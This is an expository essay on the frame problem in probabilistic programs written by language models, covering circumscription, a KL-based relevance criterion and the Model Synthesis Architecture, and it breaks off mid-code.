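# The frame problem in probabilistic models written by language models

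## The frame problem and probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is code that defines random variables and the dependencies between them, so that an algorithm can compute probabilities for some of the variables given observations of others. Statisticians and cognitive scientists usually write such programs by hand, one for each kind of problem. A language model can also write one for a single everyday situation, and an inference algorithm then runs the program to answer questions about that situation. In either case, the writer has to choose what to include in the program. This choice is a modern case of the frame problem, which arose in logic in 1969 and which philosophers later broadened into a puzzle about relevance.

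### A boat race as a program

*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition in which a probabilistic programming language is an ordinary programming language with two added constructs. One draws a value at random from a distribution, and the other conditions variables on an observation.

For a situation to model, take the one that Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, use to introduce their work. A friend invites you to an informal boat-racing tournament and tells you who has beaten whom so far, and you want to know whom to recruit for your team. Here is a much smaller version, with two rowers and invented numbers:

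```
# prior
alice_strong = flip(0.5)
ben_strong   = flip(0.5)

function alice_wins(race):
    if alice_strong and not ben_strong: return flip(0.9)
    if ben_strong and not alice_strong: return flip(0.1)
    otherwise: return flip(0.5)

# observation
observe alice_wins(race 1)

# query
return alice_strong, alice_wins(race 2)
```

The command `flip(0.9)` returns "true" with probability 0.9. The top part of the program is the prior, or what one believes before hearing any results. In this prior, each rower is as likely to be strong as not, and a strong rower usually beats a weak one. The observation is that Alice won the first race. The query is whether she is strong and whether she will win the second race.

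The simplest way to run such a program is rejection sampling, which *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) explains with a pair of dice. The computer makes the random draws, then tests the condition at the observe line. If the condition fails, it discards the run and starts again. Out of 1,000 runs of the boat program, Alice wins the first race in about 500, and the computer discards the rest. In the runs it keeps, she is strong in about 350 and wins the second race in about 330. The observation therefore raises the probability that Alice is strong from 0.50 to 0.70, and the probability that she wins the next race from 0.50 to 0.66. These new values are the posterior, the probabilities that the model gives after taking the observations into account.

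Bayes' rule gives the same numbers without any sampling. Write $X$ for the unknowns (the two strengths) and $Y$ for the observation:

$$P(X \mid Y) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(Y)}$$

The four combinations of strengths each have prior probability 0.25. Alice wins with probability 0.9 if only she is strong, 0.1 if only Ben is, and 0.5 in the other two cases. The average over all four is $P(Y) = 0.5$. The posterior for "only Alice is strong" is therefore 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.45, and the posterior for "both are strong" is 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.25. Their sum, 0.70, is the posterior probability that Alice is strong.

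The model is more useful with several observations than with one, where anyone could guess the answer. Suppose a third rower, Carla, joins under the same rules and also loses to Alice. The probability that Alice is strong rises to 0.84. The probability that Ben is strong also rises, from 0.30 to 0.33, although he has not raced again, because a loss to a strong rower is weaker evidence against him. Nobody had to write a rule for this change, because the program computes every answer from one joint distribution. This also keeps the answers consistent with each other, which Wong and colleagues give as the main attraction of such models.

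Larger programs need better algorithms. The denominator $P(Y)$ is a sum or integral over every possible setting of the unknowns, which is intractable in general, and rejection sampling discards nearly all its runs when the observation is rare. If the friend reports a winning margin of exactly 3.2 seconds, practically no run will match. Widely used languages such as Gen, Pyro, Stan and PyMC therefore let a run continue and weight it by how well it fits the observation. However, *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) argues that weighting by probability densities can produce ill-defined programs and answers that disagree with statistical theory. This problem does not arise when the observation is a plain win or loss, as in the boat program.

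An inference algorithm uses only the variables in the code. In the vignette by Wong and colleagues, one of the winners had raced with an older oar, which makes her win more impressive. The oar is a factor, meaning anything in the situation that could affect the answer, whether or not the program has a variable for it. The program above has no variable for oars, so it cannot take this information into account. Leaving the information out is an omission if it would have noticeably changed the answer.

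### The frame problem in logic

The frame problem goes back to *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969), the basic paper on the situation calculus. The situation calculus is a way of stating in logic what holds before and after an action. *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difficulty with two rules: an object has a certain colour after someone paints it that colour, and it is in a certain place after someone moves it there.

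Object A is red and stands in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the two rules, one for painting and one for moving, imply only that it is in the garden, because they do not exclude that moving an object changes its colour.

The obvious repair is to add rules for what each action leaves unchanged. For example, moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. Logicians call these rules frame axioms. Because most actions leave most properties unchanged, a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. With 50 actions and 200 properties, that is close to 10,000.

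One would like to write a single default instead, the "common sense law of inertia": an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this default because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. A conclusion drawn by default has to be withdrawn when there is an exception, for instance when somebody moves the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an old conclusion. This took longer than they had hoped, partly because of the Yale shooting problem of 1987, a simple scenario in which a naive non-monotonic treatment leads to counter-intuitive conclusions. Several adequate solutions now exist, and the encyclopedia entry describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

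In a programming language, a line that sets one variable normally leaves the others unchanged, so a language model writing a probabilistic program does not have to list everything that stays the same. This mostly solves the narrow frame problem for these programs, but the wide one remains.

### Anything could be relevant

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, saw a larger problem behind the logicians' puzzle. When a creature with many beliefs acts and the world changes, how does it update its beliefs without going through all of them? *Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) illustrates this problem with a story about robots. The first robot, R1, has its spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too.

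The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. Stevereads' *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010) quotes the passage in which this robot has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started a similar proof, when the bomb explodes. A third robot, instructed to ignore irrelevant implications, also fails. In the retelling in Conscious Entities' *Global Workspace Beats Frame Problem* (2010), it is still busy identifying all the implications it ought to ignore. Frame axioms state facts like the one about the walls, which is true and correctly proved but irrelevant to the robot's task.

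Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, took this argument furthest. He argued that anything could be relevant when working out the consequences of an action, as in testing a scientific theory, and that no limit set in advance will hold. Considering only the relevant facts is no solution, because relevance depends on the context. *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. That the cup can now be filled matters if the robot is making tea, while the bare shelf under it matters if the robot is cleaning the cupboard. One could write rules for which facts count in which context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, using features that already count as relevant in some broader context. Hubert Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts. Fodor also held that rules of thumb don't solve the problem, since someone must still decide which facts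 to consider and which to ignore.

The problem is how to recognize what is relevant, rather than a lack of memory or speed. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a search engine, which can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions of pages in a fraction of a second. Retrieval is fast once somebody has typed the words, but that does not explain how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins bear on its task. Similarly, language models have absorbed an enormous amount of text about boats, but their ability to write a correct paragraph about old oars when asked does not establish that they will consider oars when nobody mentions them.

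Not everyone accepts Fodor's framing of the problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to context-dependent relevance. He reports Dreyfus's diagnosis that the problem arises in part from assuming that intelligent behaviour works through representations. Dropping that assumption might remove the problem. Whatever the merits of this proposal for minds, it offers little to a system whose method is to write down a representation and compute with it.

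### Conditions and side effects

The qualification problem, one of two problems related to the frame problem, is that no one can list every condition that must hold for an ordinary rule to apply. McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to use, "and yet anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements". The boat-race program has a similar rule that a strong rower usually beats a weak one. This assumes that she is not ill, her boat does not leak, she has not agreed to lose, and so on. The 0.9 in the code allows for some bad luck, but the program does not specify what could go wrong.

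The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. When the robot takes the cup from the cupboard, a spoon resting in the cup moves too. A common engineering strategy is to update only what the action directly affects, which is quick but loses track of the spoon. In the boat race, a postponement to the afternoon changes the starting time, and may also change the wind and how tired the rowers are. A program that stores only the starting time will leave out these other changes when it predicts the result.

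### Closed and open worlds

In a closed world, whatever the representation leaves unstated counts as false, absent or without effect. Chess is the standard example, since the rules specify every property a piece has. In an open world, nobody can fix or know all the relevant factors in advance. Much of classical AI's success came in closed worlds, as critics such as Fodor and Dreyfus often pointed out. Wong and colleagues chose sport for their experiments because its rulebook makes it look like a closed world, but in practice it is an open one. Before hearing about a particular match, one cannot tell whether injuries, the weather or someone's new equipment will matter.

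People deal with open worlds by temporarily treating them as closed, and McCarthy wanted a logic that could do so explicitly. His test case, in the section of his paper titled *Missionaries and Cannibals*, is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowing boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A standard AI treatment represents the situation by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. McCarthy was less interested in how to find the crossing than in what justifies the step from the English text to these three numbers. A language model takes the same step when it turns a description into a program.

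Pure logic does not justify assuming that anything a puzzle leaves unmentioned is absent. McCarthy imagines someone who, given a river-crossing puzzle, proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle mentions no bridge, but nothing in it excludes one. If bridges are ruled out, the solver suggests a helicopter. When shown the proper solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it.

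McCarthy's answer was circumscription, a rule for conjecturing that the things which must have some property, given the stated facts, are the only things that have it. Let $A$ be the stated facts, $P$ the property, and $\Phi$ any candidate to replace it:

$$A(\Phi) \wedge \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \to P(x)) \;\to\; \forall x\,(P(x) \to \Phi(x))$$

In words, if the facts would still be true with $\Phi$ in place of $P$, and everything that is $\Phi$ is also $P$, then nothing is $P$ except what is $\Phi$. For example, if the facts state that A, B and C are blocks, circumscribing "is a block" lets us conclude that there are no other blocks. If we add the fact that D is a block, that conclusion no longer follows. For the river, we first write that a boat can cross unless something prevents it, and then circumscribe "prevents". If the facts do not imply that anything prevents the crossing, we conjecture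 that nothing does. If they include a leak, and leaks prevent crossings, that conjecture no longer follows. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, generalised the idea to minimising the abnormality of different aspects of a situation, and also applied it to the frame problem.

McCarthy is clear that the conclusions of circumscription are conjectures that the stated facts include everything relevant, so relevant facts may still be missing. One may treat the conjecture as a rule when solving a river-crossing puzzle, but if six real people needed to cross a river, one would treat it as a hypothesis and perhaps check for a bridge.

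McCarthy rejected the suggestion that probabilities make all this unnecessary. The suggestion was to give the bridge a probability of one in a thousand and the sea monster a much smaller one, then apply Bayes' rule. He replied that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they consider bridges and monsters at all, so they usually never set up the sample space (the set of possible outcomes) in which those things would have a probability. His reply applies fully to probabilistic programs. The boat program's outcomes consist of two strengths and the results of some races. They don't include a broken oar, so the program can't assign one even a low probability, and this omission affects every probability it returns.

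A logician who circumscribes the predicate "prevents" writes the assumption down and can withdraw it if a leak is discovered. A generated model makes a similar assumption about the variables it leaves out, but no line of code records it. For hand-written programs, an expert who knew the domain chose which variables to include and could defend the choice. Wong and colleagues divide the work into constructing a model that includes the relevant variables and reasoning within it. General algorithms for the reasoning have been studied for decades. The wide frame problem returns in the construction, which raises the question of what determines which factors get a variable when a language model writes the program.

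## What makes a factor worth including

No program can have a variable for every factor in an everyday situation, so its writer has to leave some out. This often does no harm, because the omitted variables would barely have changed the answer. In *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, Icard and Goodman (2015) proposed a criterion for when a smaller model is good enough. They meant it for human reasoners with limited time and memory, and worked it out on small causal models rather than on programs written by language models.

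### Information lost and the cost of variables

The criterion compares two models. The full model, with probability distribution $P$, contains everything the reasoner knows. A submodel, with distribution $P^*$, keeps the variables in the question and only some of the others. The best submodel is the one that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel P^*) + c(P^*)$$

The second term is the cost of using the submodel, for instance a fixed charge for each variable. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much information about the answer the submodel loses. If $x$ is a possible answer, $e$ the evidence, and $e^*$ the part of the evidence for which the submodel has variables, then

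$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel P^*) = \sum_x P(x \mid e)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x \mid e)}{P^*(x \mid e^*)}$$

To calculate the submodel's loss, we divide the full model's probability for each possible answer by the submodel's, then average the logarithms of these ratios, using the full model's probabilities as weights. The loss is zero if the two models agree, large if the submodel gives a very low probability to an answer that is quite likely under the full model, and infinite if the submodel rules that answer out. It is measured in bits, so a submodel that halves the probability of what actually happens loses one bit.

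The full model can even be infinite. In one of Icard and Goodman's examples, the air pressure each day is high or low, stays the same as the day before with probability 0.9, and produces the matching weather (sun or cloud) with probability 0.8. Tomorrow's pressure then depends in principle on every earlier day, but older days matter less and less. If the penalty for each day in the model is 0.02 bits, the best submodel never keeps more than three days, even when the weather is more persistent than in this example.

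### Mary's cycling gloves

Suppose Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and we want to know whether she has her bicycle with her. In the full model, going cycling can lead her both to wear the gloves and to have her bicycle, but she might also be wearing the gloves because she has lost her usual pair. The submodel leaves out the possibility that she lost her usual pair.

Each cause has a weight, the probability that it produces its effect by itself, and the causes act independently. The "background bias" of 0.05, also called a leak term, is the probability that an effect occurs without any of its named causes.

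Suppose that going cycling and having lost the usual gloves each have probability 0.5, and that all the weights are 1. Mary then certainly wears cycling gloves if either cause is present, and wears them with probability 0.05 if neither is. The full model gives:

- Probability of cycling gloves: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.7625
- Probability that she is going cycling, given the gloves: 0.5 / 0.7625 = 0.656
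- Probability that she has her bicycle, given the gloves: 0.656 + 0.344 × 0.05 = 0.673

Without the lost pair, the probability of cycling gloves falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The same steps then give 0.952 for going cycling and 0.955 for the bicycle. In the submodel, the gloves are near-proof of a bicycle ride, because it includes almost no other explanation for them. The loss of 0.594 bits comes from the chance that Mary has no bicycle, which is 0.327 in the full model but 0.045 in the submodel.

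The lost pair matters only when someone sees the gloves and doesn't know about the ride. If nobody has seen Mary's hands, both models give 0.525 for the bicycle, so the lost pair can be removed. It can also be removed if Mary has told us that she is going cycling, because both models then make the bicycle certain, and neither the gloves nor the reason for them adds anything. In such a case the evidence "screens off" the other variables from the question. Removing a screened-off variable loses no information and makes the model simpler, so the criterion always removes it.

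A factor also matters less when it is a rarer or weaker cause. The table gives some of Icard and Goodman's results. The weights are, in order, for cycling causing the bicycle, cycling causing the gloves, and the lost pair causing the gloves. The last column shows how much using the submodel changes the chance of being right for an agent that guesses from a single random draw.

| P(going cycling) | P(lost usual pair) | Weights | Bits lost | Change in chance of a right guess |
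|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.594 | +0.097 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.270 | +0.087 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.121 | +0.073 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.023 | −0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.000 | −0.006 |

Over more than seven million settings of these numbers, the average loss was 0.060 bits. This is small, but the average counts every combination on a grid equally. Everyday situations may not be spread evenly over that grid, so we can't infer from the average how often a real omission would cause a large loss.

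Surprisingly, the plus signs in the last column mean that the less accurate model leads to better guesses. In the first row, an agent using the full model guesses "bicycle" 67.3% of the time and is right in 56% of cases. With the submodel, it guesses "bicycle" 95.5% of the time and is right in 66%. The submodel's probability is wrong, but the error makes the agent choose the likelier answer more often. Over all the settings, however, the omission makes such an agent slightly less accurate, with about 2.4 fewer right guesses in every 100.

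A probabilistic program benefits little from this advantage, because it normally reports a probability based on many samples. Someone who acts on that probability can end up worse off. Suppose, with invented stakes, that you gain one unit if you find Mary's bicycle and lose four if the trip is wasted. The trip is worth about +0.8 units according to the submodel, but about −0.6 according to the full model.

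### Reasoning from effect to cause

Answering the question about Mary requires inferring a cause from its effect, which psychologists call diagnostic reasoning. Omitting an alternative cause usually distorts the answer less in predictive reasoning, where one infers an effect from its cause.

In another example with invented numbers, an effect has two causes. The first is present half the time and has weight 0.9. The second is always present and has weight 0.3. If we know that the first cause is present, the effect has probability 0.93 in the full model and 0.90 in a submodel without the second cause. If we instead observe the effect and infer the probability that the first cause is present, the full model gives 0.76. The submodel gives 1, because nothing else in it could have produced the effect, and the KL divergence is infinite.

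Icard and Goodman averaged over many settings of such a model and found a divergence of 0.357 for prediction. For diagnosis, they had to add a leak term to make the divergence finite, and it averaged 1.740 with a leak of 0.01 and 0.916 with a leak of 0.05. An agent that computes the probabilities exactly also makes worse choices in diagnosis, losing 0.378 in utility on average, compared with 0.174 in prediction. But an agent that acts on a single random draw loses less in diagnosis (0.044) than in prediction (0.198).

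### What people leave out

Psychologists have known since the fault-tree experiments of the 1970s that people neglect alternative causes. Icard and Goodman draw on later work by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, who compared predictive reasoning, from cause to effect, with diagnostic reasoning, from effect to cause. In a 2011 study, participants routinely ignored alternative causes in the predictive tasks, so their estimates were too low. In the diagnostic tasks, their answers reflected the number and strength of the alternatives. Response times were consistent with this difference, since diagnostic questions took longer and the time depended on the number of alternatives only for those questions.

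So people seem to use the smaller model where it does less harm, which is the better pattern by this criterion. But this match depends on how people choose. If they acted on a single draw, the opposite pattern would be better, so Icard and Goodman conclude that people must be computing something closer to the exact probabilities. The match also fails in individual cases. Fernbach and Bob Rehder found in 2013 that people neglect alternatives even when this makes their predictions badly wrong, and that memory limits do not seem to be the reason. Icard and Goodman hypothesize that people decide how much detail to include from general features of a problem, such as whether it is predictive or diagnostic.

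A stronger test comes from planning. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022, used mazes small enough for the researchers to compute the best simplification exactly. Participants moved a blue dot to a goal past seven obstacles. A simplified representation, or "construal", $c$ is a choice of which obstacles to take into account, and its value is

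$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan if only the obstacles in $c$ exist, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan does in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in $c$. Each step and each obstacle in $c$ lowers the score by one point, so an obstacle is worth including only if ignoring it leads to a noticeably worse route.

In the first experiment, 161 people each went through twelve mazes, and after each maze they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The researchers used the model to divide the 84 obstacles into those to include and those to ignore, and this division strongly predicted which ones people had noticed (effect size 0.52, large by the usual convention).

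To rule out the possibility that people simply notice whatever is near their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still determined which route was best. They asked 78 people which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just finished, and the model predicted what they remembered. In two control groups that did no planning, 88 people only looked at the same patterns and 80 followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path. The model still helped explain the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for the controls' answers. In another version, people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse, and they tended to uncover the ones the model would include.

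This is good evidence that people leave out what they do not need, at least when everything is in front of them. The participants could see or uncover all seven obstacles, so they never had to think of one that was not on the screen, as a language model has to think of an old oar that nobody has mentioned. A later study, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), applies the same account to driving. A driver who considers only the car being overtaken may hit another in the passing lane, so both belong in the driver's representation. But there, too, the objects to choose from are already given in the scene.

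### The chooser has no full model

Ho and colleagues found the best construal by computing the best plan for every subset of obstacles (128 subsets for seven obstacles) and testing each plan in the real maze. With 50 possible factors, there would be about a million billion subsets. They don't claim that people search this way, and they leave open how people find good construals.

The KL criterion has the same difficulty in a purer form. To find out that leaving out the lost gloves gives a divergence of 0.594 bits, you have to compute the answer with the gloves in the model, and then you no longer need the submodel. Icard and Goodman acknowledge that their analysis takes a "god's eye" view and does not explain how the mind finds the right submodel in time. Similarly, Davis argues in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that much of the research on bounded rationality, the study of how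 agents with limited resources should reason, may justify the way people behave without explaining how they come to behave that way. He adds that some inference problems are intractable even to approximate.

Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017), in *The Causal Frame Problem*, try to avoid the god's eye view. They object to selecting the relevant submodel before reasoning, because that submodel may itself be too large to reason over. Their method starts from the question and retrieves its causes, then their causes, and so on. At each stage it computes lower and upper bounds on the answer that hold whatever the state of the causes it has not yet retrieved.

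Suppose that every day so far in the weather model has been sunny, the usual sign of high pressure. After one step back, the probability of high pressure tomorrow lies between 0.10 and 0.90. After two steps it lies between 0.35 and 0.88, and after three between 0.64 and 0.87. If you only want to know whether high pressure is more likely than not, you can stop after three steps.

This is an improvement because the reasoner can tell when to stop without consulting the whole model. But the method follows causal links the reasoner has already stored, so its bounds are only as good as that network. If nobody has linked lost gloves to cycling gloves, no number of steps will connect them. A language model that starts from a paragraph of text has no such explicit network to follow.

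Human limitations may justify having a boundary, but they do not settle where to draw it. *The Frame Problem* presents this as Fodor's objection to rules of thumb, which he likened to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. The same objection applies to the argument that a rough boundary should be good enough because people make mistakes too. It also applies to the cost term in the criterion, which gives a reason to leave factors out. Only the KL term determines which factors to leave out, and calculating it requires the full model.

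Dreyfus's regress of contexts is a problem for anyone who tries to use rules to decide which factors to include. Take the rule "consider alternative causes when reasoning from effect to cause". We can follow it and look for other causes of Mary's gloves, but we still have to recognise that a lost pair is one and her shoe size is not. We could add a rule about lost belongings, but we would then need another for recognising when lost belongings matter.

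A reply to Fodor and Dreyfus therefore has to explain how the search stays small and why it usually finds what matters.

### Learned retrieval

The most direct reply is that a reasoner can learn what tends to be relevant to what. Brooke-Wilson, a cognitive scientist and philosopher, developed the Model Synthesis Architecture in his 2023 doctoral dissertation. This is the idea that the mind solves tasks by building small models for them on the fly. Wong and colleagues, of whom he is one, built a version in which a language model writes the small model as a probabilistic program. They describe the step from everything a reasoner knows to the program as two approximations:

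$$P(A \mid \tau, K) \;\approx\; P(A \mid \tau, K') \;\approx\; P(A \mid M)$$

Here $A$ is the answer, $\tau$ the problem, $K$ all of the reasoner's background knowledge, $K'$ the relevant part of it, and $M$ the finished program. The wide frame problem lies in the first approximation, the choice of $K'$. Wong and colleagues give this task to a language model, which reads the description and writes down what else might matter. They also keep a form of the criterion that weighs accuracy against computation. In theory, the system scores several candidate models, for instance by this trade-off, and keeps the best. In practice, a prompted language model scores the variables, so the system makes no comparison with a full model.

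Learned retrieval explains how the search can stay small. Training has adjusted the network's weights so that a mention of cycling gloves can bring up cold hands or a lost pair directly, without searching a list of facts and rejecting most of them. Learned retrieval also removes the step that started Dreyfus's regress, using a rule to recognise the context, because the network receives the whole description as input. This concedes something to Dreyfus, who used the regress to argue against selecting relevant facts by explicit rules.

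It does not explain why the retrieved factors should be the ones the criterion would select. A language model learns from what people write, and people may rarely mention a factor that makes a large difference to the answer. Scoring does not solve this problem, because the system can only choose among the candidates it has generated, and all of them may omit the lost gloves. The scoring model may also overlook the same factors as the model that wrote the candidates.

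The experimental support is also indirect. Wong and colleagues found that their system matched human judgements about sports better than a language model alone did. This supports the system as an account of human reasoning, but people neglect alternative causes, and a system that matched them perfectly would too. Agreement with people is therefore not evidence that leaving factors out does little harm to accuracy.

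### Shea's partial solution

In *Concepts at the Interface*, a book on human conceptual thought, Shea (2024) accepts that trained networks get surprisingly far and asks what their limits are. In his view, they avoid the frame problem more than they solve it. A network has learned a vast set of dispositions to produce certain outputs given certain inputs, and context is more input, so the network does not search its memories for relevant ones.

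This leads to what Shea calls the "if-then problem". Suppose you notice one evening that a tree has come into fruit, and the next morning you have to decide whether to turn left or right. For a system that works only by dispositions, the tree is one item in a long chain of inputs. The system needs a suitable response to every such chain it might meet, and there are too many possible chains. It could instead store the memory of the tree explicitly and reason with it when needed, but then it must decide which memories to look up, which raises the frame problem again. Shea points to AI systems that combine a network with a memory store and avoid having to choose by comparing the current situation with everything in the store. This exhaustive search works for a small store, but the frame problem arises because a reasoner that knows a lot can't search everything it knows.

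He proposes that people use their learned dispositions to search their memories. A concept such as "margarine" has a place in a mental space with many dimensions, where similar things lie close together. Tigers and dolphins, for example, are close in size but far apart in how dangerous they are. The task at hand can select the dimension, so a concept can have different neighbours on different occasions. Someone choosing breakfast who compares margarine on toast with a sliced apple by environmental impact may think of palm oil, and then of deforestation in Borneo, without going through everything they know about breakfast.

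Fodor found it mysterious how a computation could be sensitive to so much information at once. Shea answers with the analogy of a comet, which responds to a local gravitational field that already combines the pulls of the sun and planets. In the same way, a single step in a trained space reflects a great deal of past experience but takes little computation. This is a persuasive account of how relevance could be determined efficiently and still be sensitive to context. It goes further than learned retrieval alone because it allows for explicit reasoning about situations unlike any in the training.

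Shea's account leaves open whether the step leads to the right place. That depends on how these spaces are learned, since learning determines which things end up close together, but Shea treats learning as a separate question from the frame problem. He cites brain scans of people listening to stories, which suggest that such spaces exist, but not that searching them finds what matters. He calls the solution partial and accepts that people using it will overlook relevant facts, especially in new situations. They compensate with advice and checklists, such as a reminder to ask what cooking fuel they can buy at the remote destination of a mountaineering trip.

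Shea's account also relies on moving back and forth between retrieval and reasoning. When he imagines breakfast in bed, picturing the teacup reminds him of the teaspoon, and picturing everything together shows him that it won't all fit on the tray. A language model that writes a program once and hands it to an inference algorithm has no later chance to retrieve what it left out. The algorithm can compute that Mary almost certainly has her bicycle, but it won't add the lost gloves to the program.

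## How the Model Synthesis Architecture builds a model from a description

The Model Synthesis Architecture grew out of systems in which a language model only had to translate. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes one such system, which Tenenbaum built with Cedegao Zhang, Lio Wong and Gabriel Grand. People read about stacks of red and yellow blocks on a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model turned each description into code for a physics simulation, and the simulations predicted people's judgements almost as well as earlier simulations based on pictures. But cognitive scientists had written at least part of the code describing how the world works, so they had already decided what a scene with blocks consists of.

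Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, also helped Wong and colleagues build the Model Synthesis Architecture. He argues that AI should use language models to capture what people do with language and leave the reasoning to probabilistic programs. A fairly small language model would then be enough, because it would only have to understand the text. This argument is weaker for the Model Synthesis Architecture, where the language model also chooses the variables. Tenenbaum calls this choice "marshalling", and proposes that the mind does it by recalling fragments of models it built for similar problems and adapting them to the new one. The existing system, which he calls a "simple first prototype", uses the language model's training and a few worked examples in its prompt in place of those memories.

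The architecture makes two approximations. It first narrows everything the reasoner knows to the relevant part, then turns that part into a finished program. Either approximation can fail independently of the other. The first is poor if Mary's lost gloves never get into the notes, however good the code is, and the second is poor if the gloves are in the notes but the code leaves them out. Wong and colleagues measure neither error, since that would require an answer computed from everything a reasoner knows.

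Ideally, the system would write $k$ candidate programs $M^1, \dots, M^k$ and keep the most useful one according to some score $\Phi$:

$$M^* = \underset{i \le k}{\arg\max}\; \Phi(M^i, \tau)$$

In practice, each run of the Model Synthesis Architecture writes one program in stages and makes its selection along the way. The problem $\tau$ has three parts: a background description, some observations and some questions. The table shows the settings for one run.

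| Stage | What the language model writes | Drafts | How the system selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Code for the observations and questions | 1 | Nothing to choose from |
| Background | Prose about the relevant variables, with a list of dependencies | 8 | A prompted language model scores the drafts |
| Program | The full program | 1 | Accepts it if it runs |

### Parsing the observations and questions

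The language model first translates each observation and each question into a line of code. One of the vignettes includes a remark that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle while beating Avery at tug-of-war, which limited how hard Kay could pull from then on. In simplified notation, one of the resulting lines was:

```
condition(pulled_muscle(kay, match 1) and beat(kay, avery, match 1))
```

At this point `pulled_muscle` and `beat` are undefined placeholders. The program written later won't run unless it defines them, so a factor that someone mentions has a good chance of getting a variable.

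This stage can already lose information. The line above records the injury but not that it limited Kay afterwards, so a later stage has to add that back. Another remark described Kay as short of sleep and barely able to stay awake during the race. One parse kept both facts, while another kept only the lack of sleep. Wong and colleagues wrote a scoring prompt for this stage too, but it was of little use because they drew only one parse per program, having found that variety mattered less here than in the next stage.

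### Retrieving background knowledge

Next, the language model describes in ordinary prose which variables matter and how they affect each other. This is the first approximation, and the main point at which a factor nobody mentioned can enter the model. The language model works from the original text and the parsed lines, and writes eight drafts at a fairly high "temperature" setting, which makes them more varied.

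For the match with Kay, the chosen description restores details the parse had lost: pulled muscles are rare, and they reduce an athlete's strength in later matches. It also adds that stronger athletes probably try harder, which is not in the original text. With each draft, the language model writes a dependency graph, which lists each variable and the variables it depends on. Here, the strength with which an athlete pulls depends on intrinsic strength, effort and any earlier injury. Wong and colleagues included the graph because they found that the programs followed the prose more accurately with it.

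A second prompted language model call scores each pair of description and graph, and the system keeps the best:

$$(B^*, G^*) = \underset{i \le 8}{\arg\max}\; \Phi_{\text{relevance}}(B^i, G^i \mid \Pi_O, \Pi_Q, \tau)$$

Here $B^i$ is a description, $G^i$ is its graph, and $\Pi_O$ and $\Pi_Q$ are the parsed observations and questions. The prompt for $\Phi_{\text{relevance}}$ contains examples of suitable variables and graphs, and the language model scores a draft by judging how well it compares with them. No program exists yet, so the system can't test whether adding a variable would change the answer.

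Writing eight drafts makes a relevant detail more likely to be included only if the scorer favours drafts that mention it. Suppose, for illustration, that each draft independently has a 20% chance of mentioning the wind. There is then an 83% chance that at least one of the eight mentions it. But the system keeps one draft rather than merging them, so if mentioning the wind doesn't affect the score, the chosen draft still has only a 20% chance of mentioning it. The scorer is the same language model that wrote the drafts and usually leaves the wind out.

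The descriptions printed by Wong and colleagues mostly specify the form of variables already named in the text. For the biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting, the input included strength and shooting accuracy. The language model added that stronger athletes probably shoot better, and that speed and accuracy count equally towards a team's score. It did not mention wind, or how tired the athletes are when they stop to shoot. The example shows that a description can be selected without introducing any new cause, though one example is not enough to tell how often this happens.

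Tenenbaum writes that a mind with this architecture can in principle reason about any situation if it retrieves "at least some relevant background information" to connect the question to the observations. That information is enough to produce an answer, but the answer may be far off. The smaller model of Mary's gloves connected them to her bicycle but still gave far too high a probability that she had the bicycle with her.

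### Writing and running the program

The language model then writes the program in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language based on JavaScript. It has to define every variable in the chosen description and every placeholder from the parsing stage. Simplified, the part for Kay's injury is:

```
pulled_muscle(athlete, match) = flip(0.05)

pulling_strength(athlete, match):
    s = intrinsic_strength(athlete)
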